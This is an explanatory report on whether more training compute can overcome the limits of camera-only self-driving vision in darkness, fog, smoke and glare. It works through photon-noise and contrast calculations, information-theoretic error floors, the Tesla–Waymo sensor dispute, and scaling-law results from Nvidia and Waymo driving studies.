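# Can more training compute fix self-driving vision in darkness, fog, smoke and glare?

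## The question and the parts of a driving system it concerns

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car in place of a human driver. Nearly all such systems use cameras, and some use no other sensor to see the road. A camera depends on the light that reaches it, which darkness, fog, smoke and glare each degrade in a different way. The software that interprets the images is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Neural networks have tended to improve as developers used more computation to train them. Developers disagree on whether enough training computation would also fix poor vision in these four conditions.

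The two best-known robotaxi companies in the United States have built their cars around different answers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, fits its newest cars with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, while Tesla's robotaxis have only cameras. Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that on 3 October 2026 Musk, Tesla's chief executive, moved the closing time of the company's Austin service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. and explained why it doesn't run later. He said Tesla wants to be sure its cars won't run over pets, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

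### From the lens to the brakes

A pedestrian in a dark coat steps onto an unlit road, 40 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. The coat absorbs most of the light from the headlights, and a small remainder travels back to the camera. The lens focuses it onto the image sensor, a chip with a grid of light-sensitive cells. During the exposure, each cell turns the photons (the smallest units of light) that hit it into electric charge, and circuits on the chip convert the charge into a number. These numbers are the raw image. All later processing of that frame is arithmetic on these numbers, with no further input from the scene.

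An image processor then fills in colour, smooths out random speckle and compresses the range of brightness into fewer steps. Engineers first designed these operations for pictures that people would look at, and they can erase faint differences that a network might have used. Shrinking the image can also erase them. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a study from the chip maker Nvidia, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave their network images from three cameras, reduced to 734 by 270 pixels, ten times a second. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres between frames.

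The neural network condenses each image into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and the system's design determines how they are used. In a modular system, a perception module turns them into a list of objects, with entries such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead, moving left, confidence 35%". A prediction module then estimates where each object will go, and a planning module picks a path around them. Information can be lost between modules. If the developers have set the system to ignore anything below 50% confidence, the pedestrian in the dark coat drops off the list and the planning module picks a path as if the road were empty. Naumann and colleagues list such losses among the reasons for the move to another design, along with errors that build up from one module to the next.

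That other design is the end-to-end model, a single network trained to turn sensor input directly into a driving path. The Nvidia model combines the image features with the car's speed, acceleration and change of acceleration, plus a navigation command such as an upcoming turn. It outputs 15 points for the car to pass through over the next three seconds. It has no object list that the pedestrian could be dropped from, so engineers also have no list to inspect afterwards to find out why the car drove on.

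Tesla, Wayve and Waabi build end-to-end systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has merged its many specialised models into a few large ones, but not into a single network. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This layer can catch a bad plan, but it would probably miss a pedestrian whom no sensor had registered.

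The controller comes last and converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. If the path's points are evenly spaced in time, they get closer together as the car brakes. For the pedestrian to survive, the difference between the coat and the road has to pass through every step early enough for the car to brake in time.

This report also discusses two other sensors, lidar and radar. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures their reflections to find the distance and three-dimensional shape of whatever reflected them. Radar does the same with radio waves, in much less detail, and also directly measures how fast an object is approaching or receding.

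### What training compute is, and what it is not

A new network starts with roughly random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In training, a computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this step very many times. Naumann and colleagues used the path the recorded car actually took as the desired output.

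Training compute is the total arithmetic spent on training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 3 × (operations to run the network once) × (examples in the dataset) × (passes through the dataset)

The factor of 3 is there because working out the adjustments takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network forward.

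More compute doesn't always mean more data, though people often use the phrase that way. As the formula shows, developers can raise compute without new recordings by making more passes through the old ones. Data can also grow faster than compute. In the Nvidia study, the training sets ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, but the researchers made 20 passes through the smallest set and only two through the largest. The data therefore grew 512-fold, while compute grew only about 51-fold.

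A larger model has more parameters, so each pass takes more arithmetic. It can represent finer distinctions if the data contain them, but without enough examples the extra capacity may not help. Naumann and colleagues trained one version of their network with an 18-layer image encoder and another with a 50-layer encoder, which needs roughly twice the arithmetic per image.

The computer in the car also limits the size of the network. Training happens in a data centre over days or months, but the finished network has to run on board, many times a second. Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026) describes a chip that Waymo designed to process camera, lidar and radar data within milliseconds, in hardware that fits in the trunk and runs off the car's battery. Waymo partly works around the limit with teacher-student models, in which engineers train a large network, then train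 a small one to reproduce its outputs and install the small one. The limit is lower in older cars. *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller's history of the sensor dispute, notes Musk's admission that Teslas with the older Hardware 3 computer may never manage unsupervised driving.

Companies seldom distinguish between data, model size and training compute in public. When Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, argued for cameras in 2019, he called for a very large and varied dataset and a network sophisticated enough to learn from it. That is an argument for more data and a larger model, both of which require more compute to train.

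### Two scores for perception

Most studies of vision in bad conditions report one of two numbers.

Mean average precision (mAP) runs from 0 to 100% and measures how well a system finds and locates objects. Suppose a set of test images contains four pedestrians, and the detector draws four boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the first, second and fourth boxes are correct and the third is a false alarm, so the detector misses one pedestrian. For each correct box, we calculate the fraction of boxes up to that point that are correct: 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The missed pedestrian counts as zero. The average precision for pedestrians is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69%. If the same detector scores 91% on cars, its mAP over the two classes is 80%. Benchmarks differ mainly in how closely a box must match the object's true position to count as correct.

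Mean intersection over union (mIoU), also from 0 to 100%, measures how well a system labels every pixel with its class. For example, a pedestrian might cover 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image, with road covering the rest. If the network labels 80 pixels as pedestrian and 60 of those are correct, the overlap is 60 pixels. The union, meaning all pixels that are pedestrian in truth or by the network's label, is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120. The pedestrian class therefore scores 60/120, or 50%. The road class scores 99.4%, so the mean is about 75%. Researchers prefer mIoU because it is stricter than a plain count of correct pixels, which would give 99.4% here.

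An average score can hide important failures. In the mAP example, the score was still 80% when a quarter of the pedestrians went undetected. In its basic form, neither score reflects whether an object was detected at 60 metres or at 10, so a gain of a few points does not necessarily mean that a car will stop in time. For this reason, Naumann and colleagues also ran their models in a driving simulator and recorded the mean distance between failures.

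### Four ways to miss a pedestrian

The car could fail to brake for the pedestrian in the dark coat for four quite different reasons. A low score would record the miss but not the reason for it.

The light reaching the camera may not carry the information needed to detect the pedestrian. Thick fog scatters light from the pedestrian's coat out of its path and adds light from everywhere else, until the coat and the background have practically the same brightness at the lens. More training cannot recover the lost information. At most, a well-trained network can estimate that people often cross at such a place, which is a good reason to slow down but not evidence that this particular person is there.

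The camera can also lose information that the light carried. A low sun can drive part of the sensor to its maximum value, and a pedestrian inside the white patch then has the same pixel values as the sky. In darkness the loss is less complete. A pedestrian's coat and the road may differ by a few photons per pixel, and random variation in the count hides the difference. Because this variation averages out, a network that pools neighbouring pixels or successive frames can recover some of what no single pixel shows, and more training may make it better at this. Averaging can't recover detail from pixels stuck at the maximum. If the information was lost in the image processor or when the image was shrunk, those steps need to change.

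A third possibility is that the training data did not cover the case. Researchers call a difference between the conditions in training and those in use a distribution shift. Night driving made up 9% of the Nvidia dataset, or about 740 of the 8,192 hours, and people in dark coats in front of the car can have filled only a small part of that. More training on the same hours will not help much. New recordings will help, as will artificial ones if they are realistic enough, and developers will need extra compute to train on them.

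Finally, the model may have used the information badly. In this case, the pedestrian was visible in the pixels and the training set contained similar examples, but the output was still wrong because the network was too small or the developers stopped training too soon. The case for more compute is clearest here. But some of these failures come from the system's design, such as the 50% threshold that removed the pedestrian from the object list, and longer training doesn't change that threshold.

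Information theory makes the limit exact. Let X stand for whether a pedestrian is there, Y for the raw image and Z for the output of the network. By a theorem called the data processing inequality,

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. The output cannot carry more information about the pedestrian than the image did, and training changes only the step from Y to Z. The part of the error that no amount of training removes while the inputs stay the same is the error floor. What the theorem leaves open is how far today's networks are from the floor, and most of the dispute is about that distance.

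It is also hard to measure. The information was there if any person or program can find the pedestrian in the raw image. If none can, the information was probably missing, though a better program might still find the pedestrian.

### The positions

Tesla holds that cameras and enough training suffice. "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem," said Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice president of AI, at a conference in January 2026. New India Abroad reported him as saying that the cameras already deliver enough information and that the task is to interpret it better, without more data. In the terms used above, he places the problem in the model's use of the information. Musk takes the same view of darkness and expects cameras to do very well in it "when the AI is doing the photon count". Karpathy argued in 2019 that people drive with eyes alone and that signs,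 lights and markings are made for human vision. Cheap sensors would also put more cars on the road, which would bring in more data.

Waymo holds that a car without a human driver needs other sensors besides cameras. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". He added that in Waymo's training work, visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed, though Axios gives no figures. In a talk covered by Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called cameras alone a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product, or for roughly matching a human. Beyond that level, he argues, each further "nine" of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, say) takes about ten times the effort of the one before,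 and with weak sensing, safety gains level off too early. Laura Major, who heads the robotaxi company Motional, similarly told TechRadar that camera-based start-ups get to about 90% quickly, but that this is not enough to take the driver out.

Both sides have a financial stake in the answer. Tesla has sold millions of cars without lidar, and US regulators are investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility. Axios points out that Waymo is asking the industry to adopt standards that favour Waymo because of its long head start.

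The answer may also differ by condition. A network can get some information from faint light at night, but none from a pixel at its maximum value. No company in the dispute argues for this view, perhaps because a car has to use the same sensors in all weather. But the companies' own examples fit it rather well. Dolgov showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera picture was almost empty while the lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. Miller writes that in the 2005 desert race held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, dust from the vehicle in front blocked both camera and lidar, and only the radar still detected metal obstacles.

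## What darkness, fog, smoke and glare do to a camera image

For each pixel, a camera in effect records a count of the electrons that light has released there. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies between exposures even when the scene doesn't change. Software can find a pedestrian only if the pedestrian's pixels differ from the surrounding ones enough to stand out from this random variation.

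### Darkness

If a pixel collects N electrons on average, a single count typically strays from N by about √N. This is photon noise. It comes from the light itself, so a better camera cannot remove it. The circuits that read out the pixel add read noise, an error of r electrons that is the same in bright and dark pixels. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives

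signal-to-noise ratio = N / √(N + r²)

Treibitz and Schechner (2012) use the same model in *Resolution loss without imaging blur*. Its noise variance is a constant plus a term proportional to brightness, which agreed with their calibration of a Nikon camera. With read noise of 2 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 31.6 for a pixel that collects 1,000 electrons and about 2.7 for one that collects 10.

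Night roads are near the lower end of that range. In *ISETHDR*, a Stanford University and Ford simulation of car cameras, Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024) estimate that over large parts of a night driving scene, a small pixel collects only a few dozen photons in a 16-millisecond exposure. An unlit country road would probably give fewer.

The ratio above compares a pixel with total darkness. Detecting a pedestrian depends on the difference from the background, so that difference replaces the N on top of the fraction. For the pedestrian in the dark coat, 40 metres ahead on an unlit road, suppose that the road gives 10 electrons a pixel and the coat 8. The difference is 2 electrons and the noise is √14, or about 3.7, so the ratio is only 0.53, and one pixel gives the software almost no information about whether the pedestrian is there.

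But the pedestrian covers many pixels. Adding up n pixels multiplies the difference by n but the noise only by √n, so the ratio of difference to noise grows by a factor of √n. In a camera with 20 pixels per degree, a person 1.75 metres tall and half a metre wide covers about 720 pixels at 40 metres. Over the whole body, the ratio is about 14, which is more than enough to detect them. If a network misses this pedestrian, the cause is the network, its training or the image processing, and more training may well help.

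An object that nearly matches its background, such as Musk's grey kitten on grey tarmac, is much harder to see. Suppose the kitten measures 30 by 20 centimetres, stands 25 metres away and differs from the tarmac by 2%, or 0.2 electrons a pixel. Over the roughly 126 pixels it covers, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.6, and pooling ten frames raises it to only 1.9. In daylight, with 10,000 electrons a pixel, the ratio would be about 22. At night, brighter headlights, a larger lens or a longer exposure would help more than a better network.

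Pooling also works less well for small details, because a window larger than the detail takes in the background too. Treibitz and Schechner calculated that averaging over a square window increases the ratio by at most 1/sin(π/(2m)) for stripes m pixels wide. That is a factor of about 13 for stripes 20 pixels wide, but only 1.4 for stripes two pixels wide. Fine details therefore disappear before large shapes as the light fades. They concede that their bound looks too pessimistic for methods that adapt to edges, which preserve more detail than plain averaging, but suspect that the difference is small close to the limit of visibility, where the signal is very weak.

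How much light a network needs also depends on what it has to decide. *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (2026) describes a simulation that added only photon noise to pictures of clothing. Pullovers and shirts became indistinguishable at light levels where trousers and bags still differed clearly. At the lowest levels, people couldn't identify the objects either. A car might similarly detect something standing at the roadside in light too dim for it to tell a child from a litter bin.

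### Fog and smoke

The droplets in fog weaken the light from a pedestrian and add scattered light from the sky and the headlights. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a set of simulated foggy driving scenes, use the standard formula for the result:

brightness at the camera = J · e^(−βd) + A · (1 − e^(−βd))

J is the object's brightness close up, A is the brightness of the fog itself and d is the distance. The coefficient β measures how much light the fog removes per metre. If we measure an object's contrast C against the fog behind it, the formula reduces to

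C = C₀ · e^(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air. The visibility distance is the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains, so β is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3, divided by the visibility distance. For a visibility distance of 50 metres, β is 0.06 per metre. Each further 50 metres then divides the contrast by 20 again, so at 100 metres only 0.25% of the original remains and at 150 metres about 0.01%.

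The same formula works for smoke, but smoke particles often absorb light as well as scattering it, so the haze they form can be darker than fog. Smoke also tends to drift in plumes, so β changes along the line of sight and the exponent becomes the sum of β over the whole path. A narrow, dense plume can hide a pedestrian as well as 100 metres of even fog can, and a car can go from clear air into the plume within a second.

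Lost contrast matters mainly because camera images contain noise. Without noise, software could subtract the brightness of the fog and stretch the remaining contrast. Treibitz and Schechner did this with an artificial noise-free image and recovered distant objects completely. In a real image, the number of photons scattered by the fog varies randomly, and that variation remains after the subtraction. Stretching the contrast then amplifies the noise along with the object. According to *Joint Defogging and Demosaicking* (2016), light scattered by the fog and read noise account for most of the noise in dense fog or at long range, and defogging amplifies it drastically with distance. Restoring the original contrast at twice the visibility distance means multiplying the noise as well as the signal by 400.

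In Treibitz and Schechner's example of buildings photographed on a misty day, stretching the contrast made the outline of a building two kilometres away clearly visible, but not its windows. At 3.5 kilometres, the outline wasn't visible either.

### A pedestrian at twice the visibility distance

Suppose the visibility distance is 50 metres and a pedestrian 100 metres away is wearing clothes that would have a contrast of 0.5 in clear air. With β at 0.06 per metre, the exponent is −6, so the remaining contrast is 0.5 × 0.0025, or 0.00125.

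In this daytime example, each pixel collects 10,000 electrons, and the pedestrian's pixels differ from the surrounding fog by 12.5 electrons. The noise is √10,000, or 100 electrons (read noise is negligible at this level), so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.125 per pixel. Under a formula that Treibitz and Schechner derive for edges, the darker of two neighbouring points in the scene would also appear darker in the image about 54% of the time, barely more often than by chance.

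At this distance the pedestrian is 20 pixels tall and 5.7 wide, or about 114 pixels in all. The square root of 114 is 10.7, which brings the ratio over the whole body to about 1.3.

That is too low to be useful. A program could report every pedestrian-sized patch that is at least as dark as a pedestrian should be at this distance. It would catch half of the pedestrians, but a two-megapixel image contains about 17,500 patches of that size, and noise alone would make about 1,600 of them dark enough to report.

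A fog-chamber experiment suggests that the smallest details people can see in an image have a contrast of about three times the noise, even when they can adjust the image as they like. For *Harnessing Optical Imaging Limit through Atmospheric Scattering Media*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) photographed a test chart from 16 metres away with a sensitive 16-bit camera at a weather-service laboratory in Shanghai. Earlier work cited in the paper found that people need a contrast of about 5.5 times the noise to detect objects reliably in unprocessed images.

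Pooling ten frames multiplies the ratio by √10, from 1.3 to about 4.2. The program would then raise a false alarm in only about one pooled image in five. But this assumes that it adds up the right pixels. At ten frames a second, a pedestrian walking across the road moves 16 pixels, almost three times the width of their body, while the camera records the ten frames. The program has to line up a figure that it can't detect in any single frame. Trying many possible movements makes it more likely that noise will look like a person in at least one of them.

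Fog also moves. *Single pixel structured imaging through fog* (2021) reports that light passing through a fog chamber fluctuated mostly at frequencies below about 6 hertz. A fluctuation that affects the whole image equally does little harm because the contrast stays the same. Drifting patches of fog are a bigger problem because they can stay in place over several frames, so averaging those frames doesn't remove them.

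Even perfect pooling doesn't add much range, because contrast falls exponentially with distance. With a threshold of 3, the camera in this example could detect the pedestrian at about 88 metres in a single frame, 105 metres in ten frames and 121 metres in a hundred, so each tenfold increase in frames adds about 16 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in the second it takes to record ten frames. At the new distance a single frame has a ratio of about 3.5, so getting closer helps nearly as much as pooling. The car can still stop in time at that speed, but on a motorway the extra 16 metres might matter.

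The outdoor measurements of Chen and colleagues agree with this. They set up a chart five kilometres from the camera and averaged 200 frames, taken a tenth of a second apart. Averaging increased the range by a factor of only 1.2. The noise stopped falling after about 100 frames because part of it did not average out. The camera and chart also stood still for the whole 20 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would have travelled 280 metres.

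The number of brightness steps in an image also limits how faint an object it can show. In the model that Chen and colleagues tested, an object disappears once its contrast is smaller than one step. An 8-bit image has 256 steps, so the limit is about 0.004, three times the contrast of the pedestrian in the example. Noise that spans several steps can preserve a fainter difference, but only if it is still present when the brightness values are rounded. This is one argument for giving networks the raw image, which usually has more steps.

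Pooling pixels often works better on a dim night scene than on a foggy daytime one. Suppose the same pedestrian is 100 metres away in clear night air, and each pixel collects 10 electrons from the road or 8 from the coat. The ratio is 0.53 a pixel and 5.7 over the body. That is more than four times the value in daytime fog, although each pixel has received only a thousandth of the light, because the contrast is still 0.2, whereas the fog reduced it to 0.00125. Beyond the reach of the headlights, this advantage disappears. If the road gives 1 electron and the coat 0.8, read noise dominates and the ratio over the body drops to about 1.

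### Glare

Glare causes two kinds of damage. The first is clipping, which happens because a pixel can hold only so many electrons, say 10,000, and can't record any light beyond that. If a pedestrian is standing in front of a low sun, the exposure might be long enough for each sky pixel to receive enough light to produce 60,000 electrons, and each pedestrian pixel enough for 30,000. The camera records 10,000 for both in every frame, so pooling frames can't distinguish the pedestrian from the sky.

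Cutting the exposure to a tenth makes the pedestrian stand out clearly from the sky, with 3,000 electrons against 6,000. But a shaded roadside that gave 100 electrons a pixel now gives 10, and its signal-to-noise ratio falls from 9.8 to 2.7. A single exposure therefore loses either the bright part of the scene or some of the dark part. The problem is worse at night, when headlamps and street lights can be up to 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas near them, according to Liu and colleagues. That range is more than most sensors can capture in one shot. High-dynamic-range sensors help by combining several sensitivities in one image.

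The other kind of damage comes from stray light inside the camera. Light from a distant lamp would ideally reach a single pixel, but some of it scatters off the edge of the aperture and off dust and scratches, and some reflects back and forth between the lens surfaces. *Automatic Flare Spot Artifact Detection and Removal in Photographs* (2021) distinguishes veiling glare, a haze that lowers contrast, from ghosts, which are separate bright spots or rings. In *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024) write that a bright pixel in one corner can influence the pixel in the opposite corner. They also note that car cameras typically have simpler lenses without anti-glare coatings, because of cost and size.

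According to Liu and colleagues, the reflection from any pair of lens surfaces is typically weaker than one ten-thousandth of the light source. But if a light at night is 100,000 times as bright as the road beside it, such a reflection could still be up to ten times as bright as the road, unless it spreads over a larger area. Dirt and wear make flare worse. *Flare7K* (2022), a collection of artificial flare images, notes that nobody can keep the lens of a car-mounted camera clean all the time, and that oil stains and abrasion cause conspicuous streaks at night.

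Veiling glare harms an image as fog does, by adding light that doesn't come from the object. Suppose the road gives 40 electrons a pixel, the pedestrian's coat gives 20, and an oncoming car's headlights add 2,000 to both. The difference is still 20 electrons, but the noise rises from about 7 to 45, so the ratio of difference to noise falls from 3 to 0.44 per pixel. Over the 720 pixels of a pedestrian at 40 metres, the ratio is still about 12. In principle, then, a network could detect the pedestrian through moderate veiling glare if it has learned what glare looks like. Training is therefore much more likely to help here than with the pedestrian in the fog.

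The two kinds of damage also combine. Liu and colleagues photographed a night scene with a phone camera at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds and simulated a similar scene. Longer exposures made a cyclist in the photographs and a motorcyclist in the simulation easier to see. But at the longest exposure, flare from the headlights behind them spread and clipped so many pixels that it masked much of both riders.

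Alam and colleagues tried to remove glare by calculation. They measured how their cameras spread the light from a hole two millimetres wide, fitted a curve to it and used the curve to reverse the spreading. This requires the true brightness of the source, which a clipped pixel doesn't record, so they estimated the missing brightness from a statistical rule about typical images. Detection and other tasks improved because the estimate is good enough to subtract the haze around a lamp, though it can't recover an object inside the clipped area.

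### The limit on any network

In *Recovery Limits in Pointwise Degradation*, an earlier version of their work, Treibitz and Schechner asked whether it makes sense to develop new methods for objects that existing ones fail to recover, or whether the loss is fundamental. Their formulas cover only simple averaging, and a large network may combine pixels in ways that nobody has thought of. But the data processing inequality limits what any network's output can reveal about the scene, however large the network is and however long it trains.

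The error rate has a corresponding lower limit. The best possible program, which statisticians call the optimal Bayes classifier, works out the probability of each answer from the input and picks the most probable one. It still makes mistakes when different scenes can produce the same input, and its error rate is the error floor for that input.

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, worked out how training approaches the floor in a simple case. Each example is a list of m numbers that belongs to one of two equally common classes. The classes have different averages, and random noise hides the difference. The program computes the average of its training examples for each class, and assigns a new example to the class with the nearer average. With n training examples per class, its error rate is approximately

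error ≈ Q( √S / √(1 + (m/(2S) + 1)/n + m/(4S·n²)) )

Here √S is half the signal-to-noise ratio, and Q(x) is the probability that a normally distributed random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 exceeds x. As n grows, the two terms divided by n and n² vanish, and the error settles at Q(√S), which is the floor. For lists of 2,000 numbers, one of the settings that Turgeman and Tirer simulated, the formula gives these error rates:

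| Training examples per class | Signal-to-noise ratio of 3 | Signal-to-noise ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.1% | 43.1% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 32.6% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 24.5% |
| 100,000 | 6.7% | 22.9% |
| Unlimited (the floor) | 6.7% | 22.7% |

The program is wrong 26.1% of the time with the stronger signal and 100 examples, and 24.5% of the time with the weaker signal and 10,000 examples. These error rates are almost the same, but further training would remove about three quarters of the errors in the first case and less than a tenth in the second. A poor score in bad weather is therefore weak evidence for either side of the dispute unless we also know how the score changes with more training.

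We can also calculate the lowest possible error rate for detecting the pedestrian in the fog. Suppose a program has to decide whether a person is standing at one particular spot, and both answers are equally likely. With a ratio of 1.3, the best possible program is wrong about 25% of the time. Ten perfectly aligned frames improve the input enough to cut that to less than 2%. More training compute can't lower either figure.

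In low light, real networks probably have error rates well above the lowest the images allow. *Photon-Starved Scene Inference using Single Photon Cameras* (2021) describes networks identifying birds and cars in extremely dark images. Adding versions of the training images at several light levels improved performance by about 8 to 9%. Training the network to compute similar features from noisy and cleaner versions of an image added more than 13%, and deeper networks also did better. All the networks were tested on the same kind of dark image, so the information needed for these gains must already have been in the images.

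Cleaning up an image before it reaches a network can also help. Turgeman and Tirer prove that, in their setting, some form of preprocessing reduces the error for any finite number of training examples, because it removes variation that the program would otherwise have to learn to ignore. If preprocessing halves the length of each list without changing the difference between the classes, the error at a ratio of 3 and 1,000 examples falls from 10.6% to 8.8%. The benefit shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. They saw a similar rise and fall in the benefit when they trained an ordinary image network on noisy photographs with and without a denoiser. So a gain from denoising means that the network had not yet made full use of its input, and training might achieve the same gain. In simulated fog, Panwar and colleagues found that training a detector directly on foggy images worked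 better than defogging them first.

### What context and motion can add

People often react to things they can barely see. A driver who notices two small lights bobbing up and down at the roadside expects a cyclist, even without seeing the bicycle or rider. A well-trained network might do the same, and the calculation for the pedestrian in fog didn't account for this.

This objection is partly right. The data processing inequality applies to the whole input, including the other pixels, the earlier frames and the map. A car braking ahead, or a pair of reflectors moving like pedals, provides real information about the present scene and can lower the error floor far below what the pedestrian's own pixels would allow. Learning to use such clues takes a lot of varied data, which is one of the better arguments for large training runs. But the clues also have to reach the camera. At night they often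 do, because lamps and reflectors are bright. Thick fog at 100 metres weakens them along with everything else, and a clipped patch of the image contains none.

Training also supplies prior knowledge, meaning how likely something is before the network receives the image. *MetricAnything* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, used about 20 million images with known depths to train a network to estimate distances. In a single photograph, a small object nearby can look the same as a large one further away, so the network has to learn how large things usually are. Its accuracy improved as the training set grew.

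We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much such knowledge is worth for the pedestrian in the fog. We multiply the odds before the image by the strength of the evidence in the image. At a ratio of 1.3, a patch exactly as dark as a pedestrian would make it is only about 2.4 times as likely with a pedestrian there as without one. On a stretch of road where the chance of a pedestrian was 1 in 1,000, that evidence raises it to 0.24%. Beside a school crossing, it raises the chance from 10% to 21%, which is a good reason to brake. If nobody were there, a typical image would still leave the chance at the crossing at about 4%. The evidence from ten aligned frames would be about 7,400 times as likely with a pedestrian as without, which would raise even the 1-in-1,000 chance to 88%.

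It can be hard to tell how much of a network's output came from the image. *Seeing Beyond Haze* (2025) presents a program that uses an image generator to clean up hazy night photographs and lets users set how freely it invents detail. The results look sharp and plausible. But a plausible picture of a foggy road at night usually shows an empty road, and nothing in it would make a car's planner slow down.

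Prior knowledge is also least helpful in unusual situations. The training data contain almost nobody standing on a motorway, so when someone gets out of a broken-down car there, a network that has learned the true frequencies will start from a very low probability that a person is present. Developers can have the car brake at a lower probability, but then it will also brake more often when nobody is there.

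## What scaling studies of driving models have measured

To find out how much a network could still gain from training, researchers train many versions of it, some with more data or compute than others, and fit a curve to their errors. Such a curve is a scaling law. For driving models it usually has the form

error = F + a · x^(−b)

where x is the amount of compute, data or parameters, and F, a and b are constants that researchers adjust until the curve matches the measurements. The second term shrinks by the same fraction every time x doubles. If b is 0.4, each doubling removes about 24% of it. F stays the same however large x becomes, so the curve flattens out towards it.

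F may not be a reliable estimate of the lowest error the images allow, because a curve can also flatten when the network is too small or the recordings are too similar.

*DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that driving models improved steadily with scale in four earlier studies. Two of them, from Nvidia (April 2025) and Waymo (June 2025), are especially detailed, but only Nvidia's used camera images.

### Waymo's study of predicting traffic

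For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 networks with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. Their dataset contained 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, cut into 541 million overlapping examples. Each network used five seconds of traffic to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The error was low if the network had given a high probability to the movements that followed.

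These networks all received the positions, headings, speeds and sizes of road users, line segments describing the road, and the states of the traffic lights, but no camera images. Waymo's perception system had already extracted these inputs from the sensor data. If that system missed a pedestrian in fog, making the network larger couldn't correct the error.

The researchers first had to work out how best to spend a given amount of compute, which can pay for a large network and few examples or a small network and many. They set seven compute budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest, and trained networks of different sizes at each. Within one budget, the smallest networks do badly because they can't represent enough detail, and the largest do badly because they have seen too few examples. The errors therefore form a U when plotted against the logarithm of the network's size, N.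 Baniodeh and colleagues fitted a parabola to each U:

L(N) = L_best + k · (log N − log N_best)²

Its lowest point gives the best size for that budget, N_best, and the lowest error that the budget can buy, L_best. They repeated this with the number of examples in place of N. From the seven lowest points, they found that the best network size grows in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of examples in proportion to C^0.44, where C is the training compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should thus train a network about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples. (Multiplied together, these factors give slightly more than 10, which is within the study's margins of error.)

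The best networks were about 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same compute. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving data are uneventful, such as driving straight ahead, so a network needs many examples to learn the less common situations. Small networks suit a car's on-board computer, but a company would need more recordings than it already has to get the full benefit of ten times the compute.

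The lowest error fell as the budget grew, though by less and less. A curve with a constant matched the results much better than one without:

L(C) = a · C^b + L∞

Here b is negative, and L∞ is the fitted floor. The task must have some floor, because five seconds of movement often don't reveal whether a driver will turn off or carry straight on. But the researchers doubt that L∞ measures only this uncertainty. They suspect it also reflects other limitations, mainly the limited size of the dataset, the overlap between examples (a new one began every 1.5 seconds within the same 30-second recording) and the basic set of features that the perception system passed on.

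The perception system is the most worrying of these in poor visibility, and one result may be a sign that it loses or distorts information. The networks predicted the movements of Waymo's own car better than those of other vehicles. The researchers attribute this to the absence of perception noise, since the car has accurate data about its own movement but has to measure everyone else's. A trained safety driver is probably also more predictable than the average motorist, so noise may not explain the whole difference. The researchers suggest trying richer inputs, including features taken directly from images.

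### Nvidia's study of driving from images

Naumann and colleagues trained their networks on datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours of camera images. They used only the front camera for most of their results. The networks also received no earlier frames, so they couldn't combine frames to reduce noise. The researchers measured the distance between where a network predicted the car would be in three seconds and where the human driver took it.

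With the smaller image encoder, ResNet-18, this error was 0.936 metres after training on 4,096 hours and 0.912 metres after training on 8,192. Twice the data had made the network only 2.6% more accurate. To fit a curve, the researchers rescaled the errors so that the largest was 1, and obtained

error = 0.543 + 1.358 · x^(−0.396)

where x is the number of hours. For 8,192 hours, x^(−0.396) is about 0.028, and multiplying by 1.358 gives 0.038. The total is 0.581, so the error is already very close to the fitted floor of 0.543. Even unlimited driving data would remove only the 0.038, which is 6.6% of the total error, or about six centimetres.

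The closer the error gets to the floor, the more data each improvement takes. Naumann and colleagues calculate that a model trained on 8,192 hours of driving would need about 4,000 more hours to reduce its error by 1%, about 29,000 more for 3% and about 273,000 more for 5%. According to their fit, no amount of data would reduce it by 7%. A large company could collect 273,000 hours, since Waymo used 447,000 in its own study, but the error would fall by less than five centimetres.

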